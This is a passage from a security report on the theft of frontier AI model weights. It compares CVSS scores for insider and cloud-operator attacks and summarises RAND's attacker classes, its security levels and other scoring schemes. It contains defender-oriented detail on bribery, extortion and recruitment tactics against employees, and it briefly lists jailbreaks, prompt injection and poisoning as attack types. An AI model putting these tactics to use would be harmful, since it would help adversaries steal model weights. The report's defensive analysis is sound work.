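The definition of High is also limited to catastrophic effects on the organisation or people associated with it, such as employees and customers. Some of the worst possible consequences of weight theft would fall on strangers, for example if a thief helped someone build a weapon. Version 4.0 lets the user of a system record possible injuries to people, but FIRST attaches this "Safety" value only to losses of integrity or availability, so it doesn't apply to a theft that leaves the model intact and running. The optional Recovery metric doesn't help, because it describes whether services can resume after an attack and doesn't affect the score.

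### The same flaws under version 4.0

Version 4.0 replaces the formula with a lookup table. A vector is a combination of metric values, and counting every optional setting that affects the score gives about 15 million possible vectors. FIRST sorted them into 270 sets called MacroVectors, asked experts to compare vectors representing the sets, and used the comparisons to rank the sets by severity. Six groups of metrics determine which set a vector belongs to. Each group has numbered levels, and level 0 is the most severe.

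| Group | What it combines | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| EQ1 | Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction | 0 to 2 |
| EQ2 | Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements (conditions in the deployment that the attack depends on) | 0 to 1 |
| EQ3 | Damage to the vulnerable system | 0 to 2 |
| EQ4 | Damage to subsequent systems | 0 to 2 |
| EQ5 | Exploit Maturity (whether attacks or attack code are known) | 0 to 2 |
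| EQ6 | Damage to the vulnerable system, combined with how much that damage matters to the organisation | 0 to 1 |

The six levels written in a row form a code, and the table gives each code a score. That score applies to the worst vector with that code. To score a milder vector, the analyst counts how many steps it lies below the worst one in each group and converts each count into a share of the drop in score to the next less severe code. The analyst then subtracts the average of these shares from the table's score.

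Debian's *constants4.py*, part of an open-source CVSS library distributed with the operating system, contains the table, and Debian's *cvss4.py* contains the code for the procedure. The local administrator's flaw has the code 101200, which has a score of 7.2 in the table. For EQ1, the next set down scores 1.9 points less, and the flaw is three of the four possible steps towards it, which gives 1.425. For EQ3 and EQ6, which the method treats together, the drop is 1.5 points and the flaw is three of eight steps down, which gives 0.5625. EQ2 and EQ5 each give zero, and EQ4 is left out of the average because it has no lower set. The four figures average about 0.5, and subtracting this from 7.2 gives a final score of 6.7.

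The 4.0 scores below were calculated by hand from this table and procedure. An assessor should check them in FIRST's online calculator before using them in a formal assessment.

| Attacker | Version 3.1, Confidentiality Requirement High | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Remote administrator | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Local administrator | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Host administrator | 8.0 | 5.9 |
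| Technician | 6.4 | 5.1 |

The fair comparison is between the 4.0 scores and the adjusted 3.1 scores, because the Confidentiality Requirement defaults to High in version 4.0. Setting it to High for these flaws therefore does not change their 4.0 scores.

The remote and local administrators now have almost the same score because both belong to the same MacroVector. The host administrator has dropped from second place to fourth. He already controls the host, so the flaw gives him nothing new there, and the analyst records no damage to the vulnerable system. All the damage is to the guest, a subsequent system. Such damage scores lower in the table when the vulnerable system is unharmed.

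The Confidentiality Requirement can't correct this because EQ6 combines it only with damage to the vulnerable system. The host administrator's flaw scores 5.9 whether the organisation rates confidentiality as High, Medium or Low. In cloud hosting, the host belongs to the provider and the weights are in the guest, so the organisation can't use the requirement to make this flaw's score reflect the weights' value.

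The score depends heavily on where the analyst draws the boundary between systems. If the flaw also exposed secrets on the host that its administrator could not otherwise read, the score would rise to 8.1. FIRST also tells analysts to treat two systems as one if one works solely for the other. An analyst might apply this rule to a physical server that a provider dedicates to a single developer's virtual machine. The guest would then be part of the vulnerable system, and the flaw would score 6.7, the same as the local administrator's. All three scores describe a host operator's employee reading a developer's weights, yet one is High and the others are Medium. An assessor using version 4.0 should record which systems the analyst counted as separate.

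### Copying with permission

An administrator whose account can already read the decrypted weights does not appear in any of these tables. FIRST tells analysts to count only the additional access, privileges or other harm that results from exploiting a flaw. In its example, an attacker who can already read some data exploits a flaw to gain the ability to change that data. The analyst records a loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality.

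FIRST assesses impact by comparing the attacker's privileges before and after the attack. An administrator who copies a file he is allowed to read has the same privileges before and after, so Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability are all None, Impact is zero, and the score is 0.0 in both versions. Strictly speaking, there is no vulnerability to score, since FIRST's definition requires a weakness or flaw in how a component works.

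The rule is reasonable for its purpose, because without it every computer would be scored as severely vulnerable just for having an administrator. But it also gives the lowest possible score to the most direct way to steal weights, which is for an administrator to copy them.

The rule is less clear when the administrator already has some access. Suppose a developer has split the weights into several files, and a flaw lets an engineer who may read one of them read the rest. FIRST tells analysts to score the final level of damage, not the increase, so this counts as a High loss of confidentiality even though he could already read part of the model. Now suppose he may read every file, but a monitoring system stops large transfers out of the building. A flaw that disables the monitor doesn't let him read anything new, so confidentiality stays at None, although the flaw may be what he needs to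 take the weights out. An analyst might still record a loss of integrity, because FIRST's definition of High integrity damage includes "a complete loss of protection".

Since version 4.0, FIRST has also counted it as a loss of integrity if a user can deny having taken a critical action, for instance because of insufficient logging. CVSS can therefore score a flaw that lets an administrator erase the record of copying the weights, although it can't score the copying itself.

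In CVSS version 4.0, a Privileges Required value of High means full access to the vulnerable system's settings and files. A local administrator with that access can breach confidentiality within the same system only if something there is still closed to them, such as a file whose decryption key is held elsewhere. The scores of 4.4 and 6.7 therefore apply only where the developer has separated administration from access to the weights. Otherwise, the local administrator's score is zero.

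FIRST allows analysts to score flaws together when an attacker would use them one after another, taking the easiest way in from one flaw and the worst damage from another. If an outsider can use one flaw to become an administrator and a second to read the weights, the chain scores at least 7.5 under version 3.1, although the second flaw alone scores only 4.4. But every link has to be a vulnerability, and an administrator's willingness to take a bribe isn't a flaw in the software. If the outsider bribes an administrator to run the second attack, the score stays at 4.4, even though the outsider gets the same weights.

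### When the administrator works for another company

FIRST answers complaints that CVSS underrates insiders by saying that CVSS measures the severity of a vulnerability and should not be used alone to assess risk. It acknowledges concerns that people rely on the base score when they need a fuller assessment, and recommends considering exposure and threat as well. On this view, a flaw that only an administrator can exploit should score low because it adds little to the damage an administrator can already do. The low score does not mean that the administrator is trustworthy.

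The answer works well for a developer's own staff. If 20 engineers can already read the weights, fixing a flaw that gives those engineers another way to do so barely reduces the risk of theft. A security team should probably spend its time on the flaw that an outsider could exploit.

CVSS gives an attack a lower score if it requires privileges. This works less well for an administrator at a cloud provider, because it treats privileges on the host as if they were privileges over the weights. Suppose the developer uses confidential computing to keep the provider's administrators away from the model. An administrator then has full control of the host but no right to read the guest. A flaw in the isolation takes the administrator from no access to complete access, which is the same gain an outsider gets from a flaw that outsiders can exploit. CVSS still lowers the score of the administrator's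 attack because it requires host privileges, even though the administrator already has them through the job.

Version 3.1 partly corrects for this. The change of Scope increases the value of High privileges from 0.27 to 0.50 and raises the score in two other ways, so the host administrator scores 6.0, compared with 4.4 for the local administrator. The outsider still scores 1.5 points more than the host administrator. Version 4.0 has no such correction and scores the host administrator below the developer's own local administrator.

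An assessor might try to undo this reduction with the Modified Privileges Required metric, which overrides the original value for a particular environment. FIRST allows assessors to raise a score this way, for example when a system grants administrative privileges by default without checking who the user is. If the assessor treats the provider's operators as holding the privileges by default and changes High to None, the version 3.1 score rises from 6.0 to 7.1, or to 9.2 with a High Confidentiality Requirement. The version 4.0 score rises only from 5.9 to 6.1. This change stretches the metric's intended use, because the provider does check who its operators are. Anyone who makes it should also publish the original score.

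The defence is also somewhat inconsistent with the rest of CVSS. If severity has nothing to do with likelihood, the number of potential attackers should not matter, but FIRST scores network attacks above physical ones because more people could carry them out. That reasoning suits software that strangers can reach over the internet. It may be backwards inside a data centre, where the building's staff can easily outnumber the people with accounts on a restricted management network. The invented register for a cloud-hosted copy, for example, had 900 technicians with physical access and 20 engineers authorised to read the weights.

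CVSS scores are most misleading when used to compare hosting arrangements. On an ordinary cloud host, an operator who reads a guest's memory with the normal tools exploits no vulnerability, so this access gets no score. If the developer moves the model to hardware that blocks such access, any way around the protection counts as a vulnerability, and the list of scored flaws gets longer. An assessor who added up the scores could conclude that the better-protected system was less secure.

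Organisations use the scores as thresholds. FIRST notes that merchants who process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. A system with any of the five weight-stealing flaws would fail that test under either version, but a server whose administrators can all read the weights would pass if its software had no other serious flaws.

### Scores for real flaws

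The closest published case to the host administrator's flaw is CVE-2024-56161, a vulnerability that affected SEV-SNP, the confidential computing technology in AMD processors. Processors run on low-level instructions called microcode, which the manufacturer can update, and they are supposed to accept only updates with a valid signature. *CVE-2024-56161* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, explains that the processor checked signatures improperly, so someone with local administrator privilege could load malicious microcode and undermine the confidentiality and integrity of a protected guest.

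AMD scored the flaw at 7.2, or High, under version 3.1. It chose a Local attack vector, High complexity, High privileges, changed Scope, and High losses of both confidentiality and integrity. If Scope were unchanged, the score would be 5.7. The integrity rating matters even more for anyone interested only in theft. Without the loss of integrity, AMD's choices would give 5.3, or Medium, although the attacker could still read the weights.

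INCIBE's entry, last modified in April 2025, listed the version 4.0 score as pending. Calculated by hand, the 4.0 score is 4.5 if the analyst assigns all the damage to the guest, and 6.9 if the analyst also counts the malicious microcode as a High loss of integrity in the processor. Both scores are Medium, down from High under version 3.1, and the 2.4-point difference between them depends on what the analyst counts as part of the vulnerable system.

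AMD released new microcode, and some platforms also needed new firmware for attestation. With these updates, a guest can check the attestation report to verify that the host has the fix. This matters for cloud hosting because the host's administrator, who could exploit the flaw, may also be responsible for installing the update. The flaw requires software access to the host. Attacks that physically tamper with protected memory raise separate problems for hardware isolation.

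In a container escape, the attack runs in the other direction, from a tenant to the host. Containers are a lighter way than virtual machines to keep programs apart on one machine, and software such as the NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets them use graphics processors. Suppose a flaw lets a customer's program with only Low privileges easily break out of its container and take over the host. With a Local attack vector, changed Scope and High impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, the flaw scores 8.8 under CVSS version 3.1. If it exposes only the weights on the host, it scores 6.5, slightly above the 6.0 for a host administrator who takes the same weights from a tenant.

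Analysts also disagree about how much privilege an attack needs. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) compares NVD's choices with those of HiddenLayer, an AI security company. Across 32 vulnerabilities with eight metrics each, the two agreed on 237 of 256 choices, or about 93 per cent. They disagreed on Privileges Required three times, and NVD chose the lower requirement each time.

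HiddenLayer rated the privileges required for CVE-2024-24595 as High, while NVD rated them as Low. NVD explained that HiddenLayer had not clearly identified a level of privilege that would qualify as High, which typically means "root" or "administrator". With the other metrics unchanged, HiddenLayer's rating gives a score of 6.0 and NVD's gives 7.1, which raises the severity from Medium to High. For CVE-2024-24590 and CVE-2024-24591, HiddenLayer rated the privileges required as Low, which gives a score of 8.0, and NVD rated them as None, which gives 8.8.

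These disagreements can arise without carelessness on either side, because a published description often leaves out exactly what rights an account needs, and NVD's analysts have to choose a value anyway. The same problem would arise with a model-serving system in which "administrator" might mean someone who can restart the service, change its code or use the decryption keys. An assessor with access to the system can look up the actual permissions and should score from those instead of copying the value from a public database.

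HiddenLayer and NVD also disagreed about whether CVE-2024-24593 involved a change of Scope. HiddenLayer recorded one, but NVD could not identify a security boundary that the attack crossed. For two other flaws, NVD lowered HiddenLayer's rating of the confidentiality loss from High to Low because the leaked information appeared "non-critical/sensitive". An analyst who doesn't know that a directory contains a frontier model's weights could easily make the same choice about a flaw that exposes it.

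FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish its vector too, and an assessor should keep the two together because different flaws can get the same score. HiddenLayer scored CVE-2024-24595 at 6.0, which is also the score for the flaw that lets a host administrator read the weights in a guest. HiddenLayer's vector shows High losses of confidentiality and integrity within one security boundary. The vector for the host administrator flaw shows only a loss of confidentiality, but across a boundary that may separate two companies.

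## Rating attacks by the attacker's capacity

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) sorts attackers into five classes by resources, lists 38 ways of getting closer to the weights, and estimates how likely each class is to succeed with each one. It also sets out five levels of protection to match the classes. The list includes both bribery and software flaws, so an assessor can compare the two, whereas CVSS has no score for an administrator who takes a bribe to copy a file he is allowed to read.

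### Five classes of attacker

The classes are called operational capacities, or OCs. Nevo and colleagues define them by the size of operation an attacker can mount.

| Class | Comparable staff and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure and no access |
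| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
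| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

An operation's level depends on its resources, and the names are only examples. A cheap, untargeted attack by a capable hacking group counts as OC2. A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The levels are unevenly spaced, with the budget growing tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3.

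Insiders fit awkwardly on this scale because a disgruntled engineer doesn't have a team of ten or a million-dollar budget. Nevo and colleagues put insiders in OC3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a syndicate, although the measures only partly overlap. Each class includes the capacities of those below it, so by definition an OC4 operation can do whatever an OC3 insider can.

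### How the ratings work

RAND calls each way of getting closer to the weights an attack vector. Nevo and colleagues gathered candidates from published work and interviews, then looked for cases of their use against real systems. They kept a vector if they found such a case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real uses that were not public. The 38 vectors fall into nine categories, ranging from running unauthorised code and stealing credentials to physical break-ins, supply chain attacks and human intelligence (working on people instead of machines).

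Each class of attacker gets a score from 1 to 5 for each attack vector. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60 per cent, 4 means 60 to 80 per cent, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. These chances are for one operation against an average technology company with only widely available security. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if it does not deliver them. A 4 for bribery therefore means a 60 to 80 per cent chance of getting useful help from someone, though the attacker may still need to take other steps to get the weights.

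Nevo and colleagues leave it somewhat unclear whose chance this is. In a note to the ratings, they describe an arbitrary attacker from the class, but in their longer explanation, the score represents whichever member is best at that attack. The longer explanation is probably the better guide, because they gave its definitions to the experts. The difference matters most in OC3, where a syndicate may be best at bribing people and an insider best at copying files.

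RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six worked on information security for national security agencies, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats. The researchers asked the experts for estimates, showed them tentative scores to correct, and then held workshops where they could debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are rounded judgements of where opinion centred, not averages. The researchers overruled an expert only when the evidence contradicted them, for example if the expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attackers whose members had already carried it out several times.

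### People, places and suppliers

Fifteen of the 38 vectors depend on people, physical access or suppliers. Nevo and colleagues rate them as follows.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery or willing cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Gaining leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
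| Access approved by the organisation's leaders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planting a portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Getting hold of devices away from the main site | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Defeating physical protection built into hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Break-in by armed intruders | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
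| Seizure of the site by an army | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Services and equipment from suppliers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers' code built into the organisation's own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Bribery and extortion are likely to work for a crime syndicate but not for a lone hacker. Nevo and colleagues explain that recruiters don't have to reveal who they are or what they want. They can pose as a company that pays people to try a new product, or invent a cause that suits the employee's beliefs. For extortion, they can ask for a small favour, such as copying a harmless-looking file, and then threaten to report it. These methods could lead an employee to help a foreign state even if they would never knowingly sell it a model.

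Planting a candidate takes longer, because the attacker has to train someone and get them hired. The training is still useful if one company turns the candidate down, since many employers look for similar qualifications. An attacker can also gain leverage over a whole organisation through investments or grants, and later press it to give a partner access. Both methods score 1 for a syndicate, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one.

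Scores for physical attacks vary more. Even an amateur scores 2 for planting a portable device, and Nevo and colleagues mention a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a computer. A syndicate scores 3 for direct physical access, but even the most capable states have only an even chance of defeating the physical protection inside a security device.

Nine of the 38 attack vectors score 1 for every attacker class up to OC3 and higher only for states. (Nevo and colleagues count eight in their text.) Six of the nine involve people or physical access. An assessor who considers only criminals and insiders can therefore set aside many of the rows above, but not bribery, extortion or ordinary physical access.

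### A bribed administrator

Suppose a crime syndicate wants the weights of a model that a developer runs in its own data centre, and decides to bribe an administrator who can read the decrypted file.

1. The syndicate has about ten skilled people, several months and less than $1 million, so it belongs in OC3.
2. The relevant vector is bribery or willing cooperation.
3. The score is 4, which means a 60 to 80 per cent chance that the attempt helps the syndicate.
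4. The administrator can already read the weights, so the syndicate only has to get them out of the building. If he could not read them, it would also need a way to extend his access, which scores 5 for OC3.

Multiplying the two chances in the last step would be a mistake. It would partly count the same difficulty twice, because Nevo and colleagues told the experts to consider whether the attacker could carry out any other attacks that the vector depends on.

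CVSS gives theft by bribery a score of 0.0, while a flaw that only a local administrator can exploit scores 4.4 under version 3.1. RAND gives bribery by a syndicate the same score as exploiting a known flaw in out-of-date software or finding a new flaw. RAND's score for bribery falls to 1 if the briber is an amateur and rises to 5 if it is a state acting on a top priority, but the CVSS score does not change. The two sets of results are compatible because CVSS rates severity and RAND rates likelihood, so an assessor should report both scores and not average them.

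The RAND score doesn't change with the number of administrators, although a briber is more likely to find one in debt among 200 than among a few. None of the 38 vectors clearly describes an administrator who decides to take the weights for himself. Nevo and colleagues mention disgruntled employees under bribery and cooperation, but only as people an outside adversary might use.

A cloud provider's operator is harder to classify. If the syndicate bribes him, the assessor could score the attack as bribery, which is a 4, or as vendor access, which is only a 2, because his employer has access to the developer's systems. The chance of success is anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, depending on which score the assessor uses. Bribery seems the better choice because it describes what the syndicate does, but the assessor should record the decision.

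### The first level aimed at insiders

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the attacker classes. An SL1 system can probably stop amateur attempts, an SL2 system most opportunistic professional ones, an SL3 system crime syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by leading state institutions. For SL5, Nevo and colleagues require only a plausible claim that the system stops most top-priority state operations. Their benchmark for each level lists the measures they consider the minimum.

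The ratings helped determine the security level at which each defence belongs. A defence against an attack vector goes in the lowest level where that vector scores above 1 for the matching attackers. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Planted job candidates first score above 1 at OC4, so defences against them start at SL4.

SL3 is therefore the first level meant to stop insiders. SL2 does not cover them, although Nevo and colleagues call them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, defenders must assume that an attacker already has unexpected access. The developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, where employees cannot simply make another copy, and authorised staff work with them through software that makes copying difficult. More than one person must approve each sensitive action, and both people and programs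 monitor these actions. The developer also runs an insider threat programme, hires an elite outside team to test what an insider could do, and puts at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between public areas and the machines.

SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity, vetting of investors and hardware limits on how fast data can leave. At SL5, even approved people enter only under supervision. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

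### Hosts that the developer does not control

At the lower levels, Nevo and colleagues treat cloud providers mainly as a source of protection. Under the SL1 benchmark, developers keep most copies of the weights with standard cloud providers, whose data centres have guards. SL2 requires guarded buildings that admit only authorised people, and a standard provider's data centre already meets that requirement. These controls keep strangers out but still admit the provider's own technicians.

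SL3 is stricter and requires the developer to use a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud instead of its ordinary service. Machines that hold weights or keys must not also serve other organisations. These rules separate the developer from other customers but do less to restrain the provider's operators, who still run the machines. Confidential computing could restrain them, but the benchmark doesn't include it until SL4.

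RAND also considers on-premise hosting by customers, but it addresses its measures to the AI developer. A developer can require the SL3 measures in a customer's licence, but it must then rely on the customer's administrators to follow rules meant to restrain those same administrators.

The feasibility ratings do not distinguish between hosting arrangements. The average company the experts had in mind has SL1 security, so it keeps most of its weights in a commercial cloud. The score of 3 for a syndicate's direct physical access therefore reflects a provider's guards and locks. An assessor who applies the same score to a server in a bank's basement is guessing that the bank protects it about as well.

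### Work since 2024

RAND has since extended the method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind models. Its July 2026 report on these insights lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories and defines five insight security levels against the same five attacker classes. These levels supplement the ones for weights. A developer first needs a suitable level for its weights, and could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

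Experts in the newer study rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs, whereas bribery scored only 1 for OC1 and OC2 in 2024. This difference is weak evidence that bribing someone to steal weights has become easier, because an employee can accidentally reveal an insight, but not a file of weights, in a conversation or conference talk. RAND counts such slips among the major risks.

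The SL5 Task Force, a separate non-profit effort founded in March 2025, works on SL5, the highest level. It brings together AI developers, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and security specialists. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, whose chief executive co-leads the project, lists insider security as part of the project's scope, along with cyber, physical and supply chain security. The group's goal is that by 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

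Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the Task Force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. It is written as additions to a widely used US government catalogue of security controls and concentrates on measures that need years of preparation, such as buildings and hardware. Under the draft, the developer keeps its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections, in enclaves that physically limit how fast data can leave. If the limit were one megabit per second (an invented figure), a 500-gigabyte copy of the weights would take about 46 days to leave, even with an administrator's full cooperation. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives, so the people who carry the drives and hold the keys are also a risk.

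The draft also sorts staff into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring for those nearer the weights. Only people in the top tier may enter protected areas without an escort, and even they may not work there alone. This rule depends on where a person can go, so it should apply to data-centre contractors as well as the developer's engineers. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a state from recruiting them, or whether governments would have to help.

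RAND's middle level, SL3, may also be turning into a standard. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on securing AI data centres. The agenda (NIST, 2026) lists a talk titled "RAND SL3 Standard" by a RAND researcher, alongside one by Thiergart on SL5.

### Objections to the ratings

The ratings are expert judgements. Nevo and colleagues report that the experts differed little about ordinary hacking but a great deal about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence, which are the vectors that matter most for hosting. The experts agreed more about criminals and insiders than about states, and they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. An assessor can therefore put more trust in the jump from 1 to 4 for bribery between OC2 and OC3 than in a one-point difference between bribery and direct physical access.

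The percentages are also estimates, although they look like measured frequencies, because nobody has counted the attempts. To show that bribery works, Nevo and colleagues cite Robert Hanssen, who spied on the FBI from within and claimed to have done it for money. His case doesn't show how many people refused such offers. For armed break-ins, they cite a raid on a Chicago data centre in which thieves overpowered the guard and took the servers. Armed break-ins still score 1 for criminals, which is compatible with the raid because a type of attack that has succeeded once can still fail more than 80 per cent of the time.

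Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so rates based on public cases would be too low. That is a good reason for RAND to ask experts rather than rely on recorded attacks, but it doesn't show that the experts' answers are right. Even perfectly accurate scores would not give the risk of theft in a year, because that also depends on the number of attempts. If ten independent attackers each have a 10 per cent chance of success (a score of 1), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent.

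Some of the scores are probably out of date. In 2024, finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw scored 1 for amateurs and 2 for lone professionals. By May 2025, Thiergart could cite someone who had used OpenAI's o3 model to find such a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national effort to reach that level, Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources. The attacker classes can stay the same because they depend on what an operation can do. Someone whose AI agents do the work of ten professionals belongs in OC3, even if he works alone. The scores for each class would still need new estimates.

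RAND warned in 2024 against reading a security level as a certificate, calling its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Meeting SL3 on a developer's main systems would not protect a copy of the weights stored elsewhere. The experts disagreed about what the higher levels need. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

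Outsiders often have little evidence of which security level a company has reached. In 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but she said this was her own impression and that nobody had stated it publicly. A formal standard could give independent testers specific measures to check. Until one exists, a developer that claims SL3 should say which copies of the weights the claim covers, whether it covers theft by the host operator's staff, and who tested it.

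## Extending vulnerability scores to model weights

Under CVSS, an administrator copying a file he is allowed to read scores 0.0. RAND rates the chance of bribing him, but the rating is the same whether 20 people or 2,000 could take the bribe. An assessor could keep the CVSS score and attach the missing facts about access, such as how many people have it, which is a more modest option than inventing a new score.

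Part of the gap comes from how people define a vulnerability. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses CERT/CC's definition, which covers any conditions that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Under this definition, bad configuration and design decisions can cause a vulnerability even if the software works correctly. Giving 200 people read access to the weights could therefore qualify if the developer's policy is that nobody should be able to take them.

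A misconfigured file permission that exposes model weights would be unlikely to get a public score. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists only vulnerabilities with a CVE identifier (a number in a shared catalogue), and Spring and colleagues give misconfigured file permissions as a common example of vulnerabilities that never receive one. They also say that when US government rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in NVD. Under that reading, an agency could comply without checking who can read its files.

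### What FIRST lets an assessor add

FIRST published rules for extending CVSS with version 3.1, so that sectors such as healthcare and car manufacturing could score things that the core standard leaves out. Extensions may not change the existing metrics, constants or formulas. New metrics go into new groups, and the analyst writes them on a separate line below the CVSS vector. An extension may have its own score from 0.0 to 10.0, but it must produce that score by adjusting the CVSS score. FIRST advises people who write extensions but does not officially approve their work. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) keeps the extension framework.

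Under these rules, an assessor who thinks CVSS lowers the score too much for attacks that need administrator privileges can't raise the value for High privileges and still call the result CVSS, but can add a metric that records whose administrator it is. Giving the extension a score is harder, because there is no CVSS score to adjust when someone copies the weights with authorised access. An extension that only records information avoids this problem, and CVSS 4.0 already has "supplemental" metrics that describe a vulnerability without changing its score.

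### How other systems treat privileged access

NIST published the Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS) in 2012 to score the abuse of software features that work as intended. For example, the designers of a backup tool assume that whoever runs it wants a backup, but an administrator could use it to steal model weights without exploiting a defect. Of the existing scoring systems, CMSS comes closest to covering this kind of authorised copying.

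But CMSS takes much of its design from version 2 of CVSS, which records how many times an attacker must log in, not what rights the login carries. An ordinary user and an administrator who each log in once get the same value. Because the score is assigned to the feature, the backup tool also has the same base score whether five people can run it or 500.

The Common Weakness Scoring System (CWSS), from the American non-profit MITRE, describes privileges in more detail than CVSS. An analyst records the privileges an attacker needs and gains, and the layer at which each applies, such as the application or the whole system. These fields can describe a cloud operator who uses full control of the host to read a program inside a guest virtual machine. The analyst can also enter "unknown", which is useful when a provider will not say how many operators it has. CWSS does not record who employs the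 attacker, and like CVSS it lowers the score when an attack needs administrator rights.

OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, has a newer system for AI agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8. The analyst starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and increases it using ten "risk amplification factors", on the theory that an agent makes an ordinary flaw more dangerous. The formula also includes a threat multiplier and a factor for mitigations. Two of the ten risks that OWASP scores, access control violations and untraceable agents, matter for any coding agent that works with an engineer's permissions. AIVSS is less useful for scoring theft by the engineer himself, because the calculation starts from the CVSS score of a flaw and he can take the weights without exploiting one.

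*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, rates types of access instead of flaws. It covers outside evaluators who test a developer's closed models, and it draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in total. Each rating describes how much a type of access contributes to a kind of harm. High means the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. Medium means it meaningfully helps, and Low means its contribution is indirect or limited. The ratings for model theft are as follows.

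| Type of access | Rating for model theft | Route to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Medium | Training an imitation on its answers |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Copying the weights directly |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Copying the weights with the safety training removed |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use |

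The infrastructure row comes closest to a host operator, but its Medium rating would mislead an assessor who copied it. Hurel and colleagues had evaluators in mind, and the only route they list for infrastructure is a side-channel attack. A cloud operator who can read a guest's memory with ordinary tools has a much more direct route, so that access should probably be rated High under their definition. They call the ratings indicative and open to reclassification in other contexts.

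Three levels are also too few to separate very different thefts. An evaluator who trains an imitation gets an approximation of the model, whereas someone who copies the weights gets the model itself, yet both routes can be rated Medium. However, Hurel and colleagues also rate the risk that access continues after it should have ended, which CVSS ignores. They rate this risk High for infrastructure because such access is the hardest to detect and revoke.

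### Testing scores on AI attacks

A score helps set priorities only if it differs between cases. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tests whether attacks on language models get different ratings under four existing systems: CVSS, DREAD (an older threat-rating method), the OWASP Risk Rating and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which produces a decision instead of a number.

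They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types:

- jailbreaks by attackers who can see inside the model
- jailbreaks by attackers who can't
- prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads
- evasion of the model's filters or classifications
- inference of what was in the training data
- extraction of the model through its answers
- poisoning of the model or its training data

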